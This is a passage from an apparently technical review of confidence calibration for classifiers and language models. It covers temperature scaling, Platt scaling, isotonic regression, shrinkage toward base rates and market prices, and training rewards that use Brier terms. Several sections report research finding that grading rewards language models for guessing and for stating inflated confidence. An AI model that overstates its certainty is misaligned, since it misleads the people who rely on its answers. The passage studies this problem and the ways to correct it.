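| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes), ResNet 110 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.255 |
| Birds (images, 200 classes), ResNet 50 | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.211 |
| ImageNet (images, 1,000 classes), DenseNet 161 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.052 | no result |
| 20 News (news articles, 20 classes), DAN 3 | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.091 |
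| Film reviews (5 classes), TreeLSTM | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.024 |

Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to many classes by letting every class's raw score affect every other's. For 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and the CIFAR-100 networks had only 5,000 held-out images to fit them on. It overfit those images and left the confidence worse than before. Guo and colleagues also tried vector scaling, a simpler version that gives each class its own multiplier. The fitted multipliers were almost equal, so the method was nearly the same as temperature scaling. The researchers concluded that the confidence error in these networks had very few dimensions.

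Their account of training suggests why a single-number correction works. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by raising its confidence. On CIFAR-100, one network's error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% during part of training while its log score on those images got worse. If this process inflates all the raw scores by a similar factor, dividing them by one number corrects most of the overconfidence.

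Not all later networks had this problem. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the most accurate recent ones were among the best calibrated before any correction. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but somewhat worse calibrated after temperature scaling. A 300-fold increase in training data had no consistent effect on calibration. A builder therefore can't infer the right T from a model's size or training data. A T of 2 carried over from an older network would make some newer ones underconfident, while a T fitted to those networks would be close to 1.

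Correcting with a single number isn't always best, even for networks of this general kind. *When to Act* (2026) tested a network that predicts what a person intends to do, so that an assistive robot can help. The network's top guess was right about 40% of the time. Isotonic regression cut the ECE for that guess about tenfold, to 0.039, against 0.071 for temperature scaling and 0.085 for Platt scaling. But Platt scaling had a better log score than temperature scaling (2.06 against 2.22), so the choice between those two depends on which measure matters more to the builder.

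### Confidence written in words

Language models that write their confidence as text make a different kind of error. In Shen's tests, they stated much the same confidence whether they were mostly right or mostly wrong. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on every set of questions, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Correcting this requires shifting the stated confidence down to the right level, which temperature scaling can't do.

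In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) show how much difference a fitted correction makes. They had two small open models answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 99. The questions came from PopQA and NQOpen, which contain open-ended factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The researchers fitted each correction on half of the answers and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half.

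| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram | Isotonic | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.232 | 0.078 | 0.026 |

On MMLU, temperature scaling was enough, and histogram binning made things worse. On the open-ended questions, temperature scaling left errors of 25 to 30 points that Platt scaling almost eliminated. A cap would have been nearly useless there. Since no answer could have a confidence above 99%, a 95% cap could have lowered Llama's average confidence, which was 57 points too high, by at most four points.

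### The 50% barrier

Temperature scaling fails on PopQA because it can't move a probability across 50%. It divides the log-odds by a positive number T, so positive log-odds stay positive. If a model writes 90% for every answer and is right 20% of the time, its confidence becomes 75% with T = 2, 55.5% with T = 10, and 50.5% with T = 100. Platt scaling can also add a constant to the log-odds, and adding −3.58 brings the confidence to 20%.

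Shen turned this into a lower limit on the remaining error. If every stated confidence is above 50% and the model's accuracy is below 50%, then after temperature scaling with any T

ECE > 0.5 − accuracy

The ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because it adds up the bins' errors without letting positive and negative ones cancel. Average confidence is still above 0.5 after temperature scaling, so the ECE must be larger than 0.5 minus the accuracy. If nearly all of Llama's stated confidences on PopQA were above 50%, the ECE of 0.302 that remained after scaling implies that the model got about 20% of the questions right.

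Shen's measurements fit the limit well. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and questions, the search for T reached its maximum of 100. The remaining ECE was within one percentage point of the limit, 0.5 minus the accuracy, in five of those eight and within about three points in the other three. One of the smallest models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, correctly answered 22.4% of a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, so the limit was 0.276. Temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.283, while Platt scaling left 0.060.

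A fitted T that reaches the edge of its range is therefore a useful sign that the system's confidence is in the wrong place and that shrinking it further toward 50% won't fix the problem.

The 50% barrier applies only when the correction works on a single number for "right" against "wrong". When a network chooses among several options, a very large T makes them all equally likely, so with four options confidence can fall as low as 25%. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so its limit is close to zero.

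In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on three sets of maths problems and measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. On the hardest set, GSMHard, Llama-3.2-3B was right 25.8% of the time and its ECE was 0.725. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.105, well below the 0.242 that the barrier would have imposed on written confidence.

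Isotonic regression had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 15 combinations of model and problem set, the reverse of the pattern in the older image networks. Ma and colleagues also asked each model whether its answer was true and used the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. For that measure, they compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling and found the two about even. Platt scaling was better in eight combinations, isotonic regression was better in six, and one was a tie. In most of these cases, the extra flexibility of isotonic regression's staircase added little over Platt scaling's straight line with a constant.

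### Larger and commercial models

Fitted corrections also work on larger models. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) applied four of them to Llama-3.3-70B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters as the Llama that Zhao and colleagues tested. The four were temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration, a relative of Platt scaling that can treat the top and bottom of the range differently. All four substantially reduced calibration error. Calibration was poor in places before correction, with a smoothed version of the ECE at 0.543 on open-ended questions, of which the model got 42.6% right.

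Nikas and colleagues had only 684 usable questions in one dataset. They divided the questions into ten parts, fitted each correction on nine of them and tested it on the tenth, then rotated until every part had served as the test. They repeated this process 20 times with different divisions. This is a good way to use a short record, because every question is used for both fitting and testing, but never for both in the same round.

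*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for commercial models, where outsiders often see only the text. The researchers collected written confidence from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 and from the open model Qwen3.5 on 20 benchmarks. The ECE was 0.299 before correction, 0.034 after Platt scaling and 0.009 after isotonic regression. The researchers favoured benchmarks on which strong models often fail, so the 0.299 probably overstates how overconfident these models are in everyday use. The improvement is still large for a correction that needs no access to the model.

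The Brier score shows a more modest improvement, from 0.326 to 0.232 with Platt scaling and 0.231 with isotonic regression. About 52% of the answers were right, so a system that stated 52% every time would have scored about 0.249. After correction, the stated confidence matched accuracy on average but was little help in deciding which answers to trust, since both methods leave the ranking of answers essentially unchanged. Hayes and colleagues also trained a separate model to read each question and answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. Its ECE was worse, at 0.107, but its Brier score was much better, at 0.164, because it was far better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

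The same caution applies to Platt scaling's ECE of 0.008 on PopQA, since stating 20% confidence for every answer would also have given an ECE near zero.

One likely cause of the overconfidence is preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people rate highly. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this training can worsen overconfidence in written numbers, and that models are often more overconfident after it than before. Developers should therefore refit the correction after each further round of preference training, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

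### Errors hidden within groups

A fitted correction can be right on average but wrong for every kind of question. Suppose a system gives 80% confidence to 100 answers about maths and 100 about law, and gets 95 of the maths answers and 65 of the law answers right. It is right on 160 of the 200, or 80%, so it appears to need no correction. Yet its confidence is 15 points too low for maths and 15 points too high for law. A correction based only on the stated probability can't fix both errors, because it has to give both groups the same new probability.

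The obvious reply is to fit a separate map for each group, and the evidence suggests that groups can differ widely. Shen found that the best T for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on the questions about misconceptions. The first value changes a confidence of 90% to 90.6%, and the second changes it to 56%. A single T fitted to the pooled questions would be badly wrong for at least one of the two sets.

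The fits that Ma and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B show what changes from group to group. These are the Platt scaling results for the model's confidence that its own answer is true:

| Maths problems | Accuracy | Slope a | Constant b | 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 84% |
| SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.54 | 0.43 | 83% |
| GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.57 | −1.74 | 38% |

The slope is nearly the same for all three, so the model exaggerates by a similar factor in each. The constant changes with the difficulty of the problems. Llama-3.2-3B shows the same pattern, with slopes between 0.61 and 0.79 and constants of 1.07, 0.80 and −1.36. For models like these, a builder could estimate one slope from the whole record and a separate constant from each group's results.

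Choosing the right groups is difficult. Shen compared three ways of fitting T, using the 14 combinations in which temperature scaling wasn't blocked by the 50% barrier. A single T for everything gave an average ECE of 0.157, and a separate T for each set of questions, shared by all the models, was barely better at 0.155. A separate T for each model on each set gave 0.072. Shen concludes that knowing the model halves the error, but the comparison doesn't include one T per model across both sets of questions, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the model alone.

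### The price of separate maps

Splitting the record leaves fewer answers for fitting each correction. If 80% of 200 answers are right, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 5.5 percentage points. If the builder splits the answers evenly into ten subjects, each has only 20, and the margin grows to about 17.5 points. A 15-point correction for law could then be due to chance, and applying it in full could make the confidence on law answers less accurate.

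A compromise is to move each group's correction only part of the way from the pooled value to the group's own estimate, keeping small groups closer to the pooled value. One common rule gives the group's estimate a weight of n / (n + k), where n is the number of answers in the group and k is larger when the groups are more alike. With k = 60, the correction moves a quarter of the way for a group of 20 answers and more than three quarters of the way for a group of 200.

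Correcting a single group takes a modest amount of data. Ma and colleagues found that 50 examples were enough for substantial improvements. Hayes and colleagues used 100 labelled answers per model to correct their trained estimator's scores for four models it had never seen. The pooled ECE fell from 0.259 to 0.076 with Platt scaling and to 0.058 with isotonic regression. But the number of groups grows quickly. Ten subjects, three levels of difficulty and two question formats make 60 groups, so at 100 answers each the builder needs 6,000 checked answers.

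A system that is usually right needs a larger record of past answers, because the fit depends heavily on seeing some mistakes. Ma and colleagues found that the easier problem sets needed more examples than the hard one. At 94% accuracy, 50 answers contain about three errors. One of their models had about that accuracy on SVAMP, and its fitted Platt slope was −0.30, which would give its more confident answers lower probabilities than its less confident ones. The negative slope probably reflects a shortage of errors in the record more than a real inverse relationship between confidence and accuracy.

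Ma and colleagues suggest collecting extra wrong answers to make small records more useful. This can work, but the builder has to weight the answers back to their real proportions before fitting the correction. Otherwise the system will look less accurate than it is, and the correction will set its confidence too low.

Some groups are also hard to recognize in use. A builder can usually tell a law question from a maths question, but the three problem sets above are all maths and differ mainly in difficulty. New questions don't come with a difficulty label, though sometimes a visible feature can stand in for one. GSMHard consists of GSM8K problems with much larger numbers put in, so a simple check on the size of the numbers would match most questions to the right map. Where no such feature exists, the builder has to use the pooled correction, which will leave confidence too high on the hard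 questions and too low on the easy ones.

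## The case for shrinking toward a base rate

Supporters of shrinking toward a base rate argue that an overconfident probability should move back toward the estimate people had before they asked the system, and that this estimate is rarely 50%. Calculating a base rate requires only a record of the events, which often exists before anyone has built the system, while a fitted correction requires a record of the system's own past answers.

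Suppose a system gives a firm a 40% chance of going bankrupt this year, when 2% of similar firms do. Shrinking that forecast halfway toward 50% raises it to 45%, further from the base rate, while shrinking it halfway toward the base rate lowers it to 21%. If 10% of firms given a 40% forecast go bankrupt, the error adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score at 40%, 0.12 at 45% and 0.01 at 21%.

The system gave too much weight to its evidence about this firm. It went from a base rate of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, to a forecast of 40%, or odds of 1 to 1.5, which multiplied the odds by about 33. Moving the forecast halfway back to the base rate on the log-odds scale reduces that multiplier to its square root, about 5.7, and gives a forecast of 10.4%. This discounts the evidence but keeps the base rate, whereas shrinking toward 50% would also discount the base rate, which nobody had a reason to doubt.

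Shrinking each forecast toward its own base rate can also improve how the forecasts rank events by likelihood, which shrinking them all toward one fixed point can't do. If the system gives 40% to two events with base rates of 2% and 50%, moving each forecast halfway to its base rate changes them to 21% and 45%.

### A warning about 50%

An anonymous workshop submission, *Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* (2025), shows how little of a forecast may remain after shrinkage toward 50%. Six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered 483 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Manifold, without searching for news. All six had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. The linear shrinkage that gave each model its best score moved its forecasts between 66% and 97% of the way to 50%. At 97%, every forecast ends up between 48.5% and 51.5%.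 The corrected scores were between 0.221 and 0.251, so the correction helped mostly by removing the forecasts' differences from 50%.

In one figure in the submission, a model gives a 99.9% chance that a nuclear weapon would be detonated in 2024, and its forecast falls to 45.5% after several copies of the model discuss it. Neither linear shrinkage toward 50% nor temperature scaling can move a forecast across 50%, and shrinking this one nine tenths of the way to 50% would leave it at 55%. North Korea tested nuclear weapons in five of the 25 years before 2024, a base rate of 20%, and shrinking the forecast nine tenths of the way to that rate would leave it at 28%.

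These models were weak by current standards, and the only worked example in their basic prompt had the answer "Yes", which may have pushed them toward yes. The submission also reports that conversation improved Llama-3.1-8B's score by 19.7%, but the scores beside that figure, 0.282 and 0.275, differ by only 2.5%. An appendix gives the starting score as 0.342, which would fit the 19.7%.

### Why shrinkage reduces error

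The statistical argument for shrinkage goes back to a 1961 result by Willard James and Charles Stein. When someone estimates three or more quantities from noisy data, pulling all the estimates toward a common point by the right amount lowers the expected total squared error.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tried this on 18 baseball players. They took each player's batting average over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and predicted his average for the rest of it. Their formula was

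estimate = group mean + (1 − (k − 3) / V) × (player's average − group mean)

where k is the number of players and V measures how widely their averages vary, in units of the variation that luck produces. (They first transformed the averages so that all had about the same amount of noise.) If all 18 players had been equally good, V would have been about 17. It was about 19, so most of the differences looked like luck, and the formula moved every player 79% of the way to the mean.

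| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunk estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Spencer | .311 | .273 | .270 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

Total squared error fell by 71%, and the estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players. Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. His earlier seasons had shown that he was an outstanding hitter, and the formula treated too much of his record as luck. Shrinkage will likewise move an AI system's estimate too far when the system has found strong evidence about an unusual case. Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far the formula could move any one player's estimate. One such limit gave Clemente .334 and lowered the total error further.

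Noisier estimates should move further toward the common point, just as the corrections for small groups should stay closer to the pooled value. An estimate should move D / (A + D) of the way, where D is the variance of the noise and A is the variance of the true values around the common point. Moving halfway is right when the two variances are equal. Efron and Morris applied a version of this rule to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The rule cut one city's excess over the expected rate from 29% to 3.5%, where the standard error was 30 points. It cut another city's excess only from 21% to 19%, where the standard error was 4 points.

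Vassend, Sober and Fitelson stress in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that the guarantee covers the total error, not each estimate. It holds for any common point that the statistician fixes in advance, even an arbitrary one, but a poor choice brings almost no benefit. For 18 quantities whose raw estimates have an expected total error of 18, shrinking toward exactly the right values reduces it to 2. If the squared distances between the target and the true values add up to 1,000 on the same scale, the total falls only to 17.75. The guarantee also depends on letting the data set the amount of shrinkage, so that estimates move less when they are far from the target. It doesn't cover someone who always moves forecasts halfway toward a bad base rate.

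Shrinking an AI system's forecasts toward a base rate requires an estimate of how noisy they are. With batting averages, that estimate comes from the number of at-bats. Running a forecasting system repeatedly on the same question shows some of the noise, but misses any error that every run shares. It is safer to choose the amount of shrinkage by fitting it to past forecasts. This still requires a track record, but only to estimate one number.

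### Historical frequencies and the choice of class

The simplest reference point is how often similar events have happened, and it can be hard to beat. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, sampled 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and gave six models only the question. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, always forecasting the base rate, the overall share of yes outcomes, scored 0.216 (lower is better). Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, so replacing all its forecasts with the base rate would have improved its score. However, Li and colleagues calculated the base rate from the same questions, and a forecaster would have had to estimate it beforehand.

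*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) makes this comparison with the Brier skill score, the proportion by which a system improves on the base rate's score. By that measure, the Claude models in Li and colleagues' test were 11% to 15% better than the base rate, and Qwen2.5-7B was 8% worse.

The share of all past questions that resolved yes is a crude target for shrinking because it depends on how questions are worded. Suppose that share is 32%, and a system gives a bill a 50% chance of passing. Shrinking halfway toward 32% gives the bill a 41% chance of passing. If the question had asked whether the bill would fail, the same procedure would have given a 41% chance of failing, and so a 59% chance of passing. Vassend and colleagues describe the same contradiction in estimates of the shares of foreign and domestic cars. A base rate for bills of this kind avoids the contradiction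 because the rate for failing is 100% minus the rate for passing.

The base rate depends on which bills count as the same kind. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if he is a typical attendee, 10% if he is a typical Scout and 33% if he is a typical Canadian. If a system's estimate is 60%, shrinking it halfway gives about 80%, 35% or 47%, so the choice of class determines whether the correction raises or lowers the estimate. The same problem affects the nuclear forecast. Nobody detonated a nuclear weapon in the six years before 2024, and using those years in place of the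 previous 25 would lower the corrected forecast from 28% to 10%.

Starting from a base rate still requires judgment, because someone must first decide which events count as similar. The forum post *Multitudinous outside views* raises this objection, which is correct but applies to the alternatives too. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major interpretation of probability has a version of the problem. Choosing 50% is also a judgment, and for bankruptcies or nuclear detonations it is a much worse one than any plausible frequency.

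Roth and Tolbert argue that data can settle much of the disagreement when someone makes many predictions. Suppose one builder takes base rates from a firm's industry and another takes them from its size. They can collect all the firms for which the industry rate is at least ten percentage points higher than the size rate, and check what share went bankrupt. That share can't match both builders' average rates, so at least one of them has to correct their rates for that group. They can repeat this until large disagreements are rare. The method needs enough firms in each disputed group, and it doesn't determine which reference class is right for Alfred.

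For a one-off question, the builder should at least choose the reference class before seeing the system's answer. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (Perlman and Chaudhuri, 2012) shows that shrinking toward a point chosen by looking at the data, without reliable prior knowledge, is likely to increase the error. A builder who sees an answer of 40% and then looks for a class that makes it seem reasonable makes a similar mistake.

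### Market prices

A market price applies to the exact question being forecast, so nobody has to choose a reference class. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system that searches the web, measured how much weight to give the price. The researchers averaged the system's forecast with the market price, using the weights that gave the best Brier score. This is linear shrinkage with the price as the reference point. They tested each blend on questions left out of the fit.

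| Questions | System alone | Market alone | Blend | Weight on market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.67 |
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.14 |

On heavily traded markets, the best correction moved the system's forecast two thirds of the way to the market price. A forecast of 40% against a price of 10% would become 20%. The blend was more accurate than either the forecast or the price alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price didn't reflect, even though the price was the better predictor.

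On questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, blending the system's forecast with the market price made it slightly worse. The 0.075 score in that comparison matches the score reported elsewhere for a version that already had access to the market price. A version without access scored 0.085. If the blend used the version with the price, it counted the same information twice. Builders should check what information a system was given before shrinking its forecast toward a price.

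The right weight also depends on how soon the question will resolve. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that market prices were the most accurate forecasts shortly before a question resolved but less accurate than several leading models far in advance. Prices can also be miscalibrated. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) studies a bias that, in its classic form, makes prices too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. In these markets, the bias changes over time. A builder with enough past prices can correct for miscalibration before using a market price, but many questions have no market.

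### Crowd forecasts and beliefs about others

The average of several people's forecasts can be used in place of a price. It combines what everyone knew at the start with what each person learned separately, and only the shared knowledge is a suitable prior for shrinkage. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs*, separate the two without past data by asking each person for a probability and a guess at the average of the others' probabilities.

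Someone with no private information should expect the others to average the same number as their own. Someone whose private evidence points to yes will give a higher probability than they expect from the others. Peker and Wilkening therefore fit a straight line that predicts people's guesses about others from their own forecasts, and find the point where the two are equal. If the line is

guess about others = 0.28 + 0.6 × own forecast

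the two are equal at 0.28 / (1 − 0.6) = 70%, which is the estimated shared prior.

Peker and Wilkening then extremize the average away from this prior instead of away from 50%. If the prior is 70%, an average of 60% means that people's private evidence pointed toward no. Multiplying the average's distance from the prior by 2.5 on the log-odds scale lowers the forecast to 44%, while extremizing away from 50% by the same factor would raise it to 73%.

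The method was tested on 908 tasks, mostly true-or-false statements about science, with about 80 to 100 people answering each. In 263 tasks, the average answer was above 50% although the statement was false, and the method correctly lowered 223 of those averages. It also wrongly lowered 146 of the 415 averages that were above 50% for true statements. Overall, it chose the right direction in 77% of tasks, compared with 69% for moving averages further from 50%. Brier scores improved clearly on the science statements and on questions about whether a US state's largest city is its capital, but not on questions about art prices or American football.

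A builder could use the same estimate to shrink an overconfident AI forecast toward the prior, but these experiments don't show that this would help. The shared prior was often wrong. For example, many people assume that a state's largest city is its capital, and shrinking a forecast toward that prior would move it toward the wrong answer. In 77% of the tasks, the crowd's average lay between the prior and the truth. Shrinking toward the prior makes sense only for a system that has overreacted to its evidence, and the crowds in these experiments had mostly underreacted to theirs.

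## The case for retraining the model or leaving its number alone

Caps, fitted corrections and shrinkage all change a model's confidence number after the model produces it. Some researchers would rather change the training so that the model produces a better number. Others would leave an overconfident number as it is, because a system that passes its doubtful answers to a person only has to identify which answers are the most doubtful.

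### How grading rewards guessing

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In the second stage, developers adjust it with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and learns from the reward each one receives.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining tends to leave token probabilities calibrated. Pretraining optimizes a log score, and if a model's higher probabilities were all too high, scaling them down would improve that score. A model near the best score it can reach should therefore have little of this error left. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit the argument, since calibration was good after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning.

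Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models in the later stage. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, yet it had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

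Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a model with probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 3 points makes answering worthwhile above 75% confidence, and a penalty of 9 points makes it worthwhile above 90%.

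Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers isn't enough. Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

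This account explains why models answer when they should abstain. It explains inflated confidence numbers less well, because right-or-wrong grading doesn't depend on the number. A correct answer gets the same score whether the model states 60% or 100% confidence.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the number count by subtracting a Brier score from the usual reward:

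reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model's expected score is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.43 for stating 95% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

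The reward needs both parts, because with the Brier term alone a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that replacing the Brier score with the log score brings this problem back. The deliberately wrong answer then scores 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. A cap inside the reward that limited stated confidence to between 1% and 99% would prevent this if each right answer were also worth 4.6 points instead of 1.

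Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, unfamiliar datasets | AUROC, unfamiliar datasets |
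|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with a Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model that learned only from right answers had an ECE and Brier score of 0.37, the same as its error rate, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence for nearly every answer. But it was already badly overconfident before this training, so grading can't be the only cause.

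The ECE of 0.03 makes the new reward look better than it is, because the model's Brier score of 0.21 is not much better than the 0.235 it would get by always stating 62% confidence. The AUROC of 0.69, against 0.50 for the model rewarded only for right answers, is better evidence for the new reward. The model's confidence also remained somewhat informative on unfamiliar datasets, where its Brier score was again 0.21. It would have scored about 0.25 by always stating its average accuracy there, which nobody would have known beforehand.

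Prompting a model to reflect more improved its calibration much less than changing its reward did. When the researchers prompted the model rewarded only for correct answers to analyze its own uncertainty, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) got a stronger result with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is algebraically the same reward Damani and colleagues used. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, and the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.23, so the model had learned to separate its better answers from its worse ones. The share of its errors that were strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

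They also trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. A small classifier then read the model's internal state at that point and decided whether to search for more evidence. In one test, this triggered a search for 88% of the wrong answers, compared with 15% before training. A confidence number at the end of an answer can't trigger a search during the reasoning, because the model has already committed to its answer.

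### When the model never tries a low number

Reinforcement learning gives a model feedback only on the confidence numbers it writes, so a model that writes 95% beside almost every answer is rarely rewarded for writing 40%, even when 40% would score higher. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves that the strength of training's push toward or away from a number is at most proportional to how often the model writes it. Three open models wrote a number below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses and gave high confidence to most of their wrong answers.

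The researchers then trained one of the three, Qwen3-8B, with the Brier reward. The trained model mostly gave the same few confidence values, and its confidence responded weakly to difficulty. Between an easier and a harder set of maths problems, accuracy fell by 39.1% but average confidence fell by only 9.7%. The ECE improved during training, but the AUROC didn't. On the maths benchmarks, however, the finished model ranked its answers better than the original did, with an average AUROC of 0.82 against 0.72.

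Their solution is to show the model a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. The base model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, which still average 60%. The model then learns from equal numbers of examples at each target, and copies the reasoning only from right answers. This preparation lowered the ECE after training with the Brier reward from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. The preparation alone made the ranking worse on general questions, where the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so it does not replace the reinforcement learning.

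Examples meant to prepare a model for training can also lower its accuracy. Before training a model on maths, Damani and colleagues gave it 500 examples of how to analyze its uncertainty. Its calibration improved, but its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples.

Retraining also requires control of the model's weights, which most users of commercial systems don't have. Those who can retrain should do so when the model barely distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, since an output correction can't supply the missing information. They will probably still need a correction afterward. An ECE of 0.18 or 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is large, and a correction fitted to a few hundred checked answers from the new setting would remove much of it.

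### Ranking and the decision to abstain

In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and also lowers risk if confidence is informative. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

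A strictly increasing correction can't change this curve, because it keeps the answers in the same order. The 100 most confident answers stay the same, and so do the errors among them. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling therefore don't help someone who wants the system to answer half of all questions as accurately as possible.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, using MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. They wanted a system that answered only when it could be at least 75% accurate. One of their models, trained only on right answers to non-medical questions, was right just 66.6% of the time even when it stated 100% confidence, so no threshold could reach the target. They then fitted a temperature of about 47.9, which squeezes the range from 0% to 100% into roughly 38% to 62%. The model's stated confidences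 were all 50% or higher, so they ended up between 50% and 62%. The highest available threshold fell from 100% to 62%, but it selected the same answers, so accuracy stayed at 66.6%.

Such a large T also shows how crude the confidence was. It turns a stated 99% into 52% and a stated 90% into 51%. Only answers at exactly 100% end up near 62%, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite and the software has to substitute a number just below 100%.

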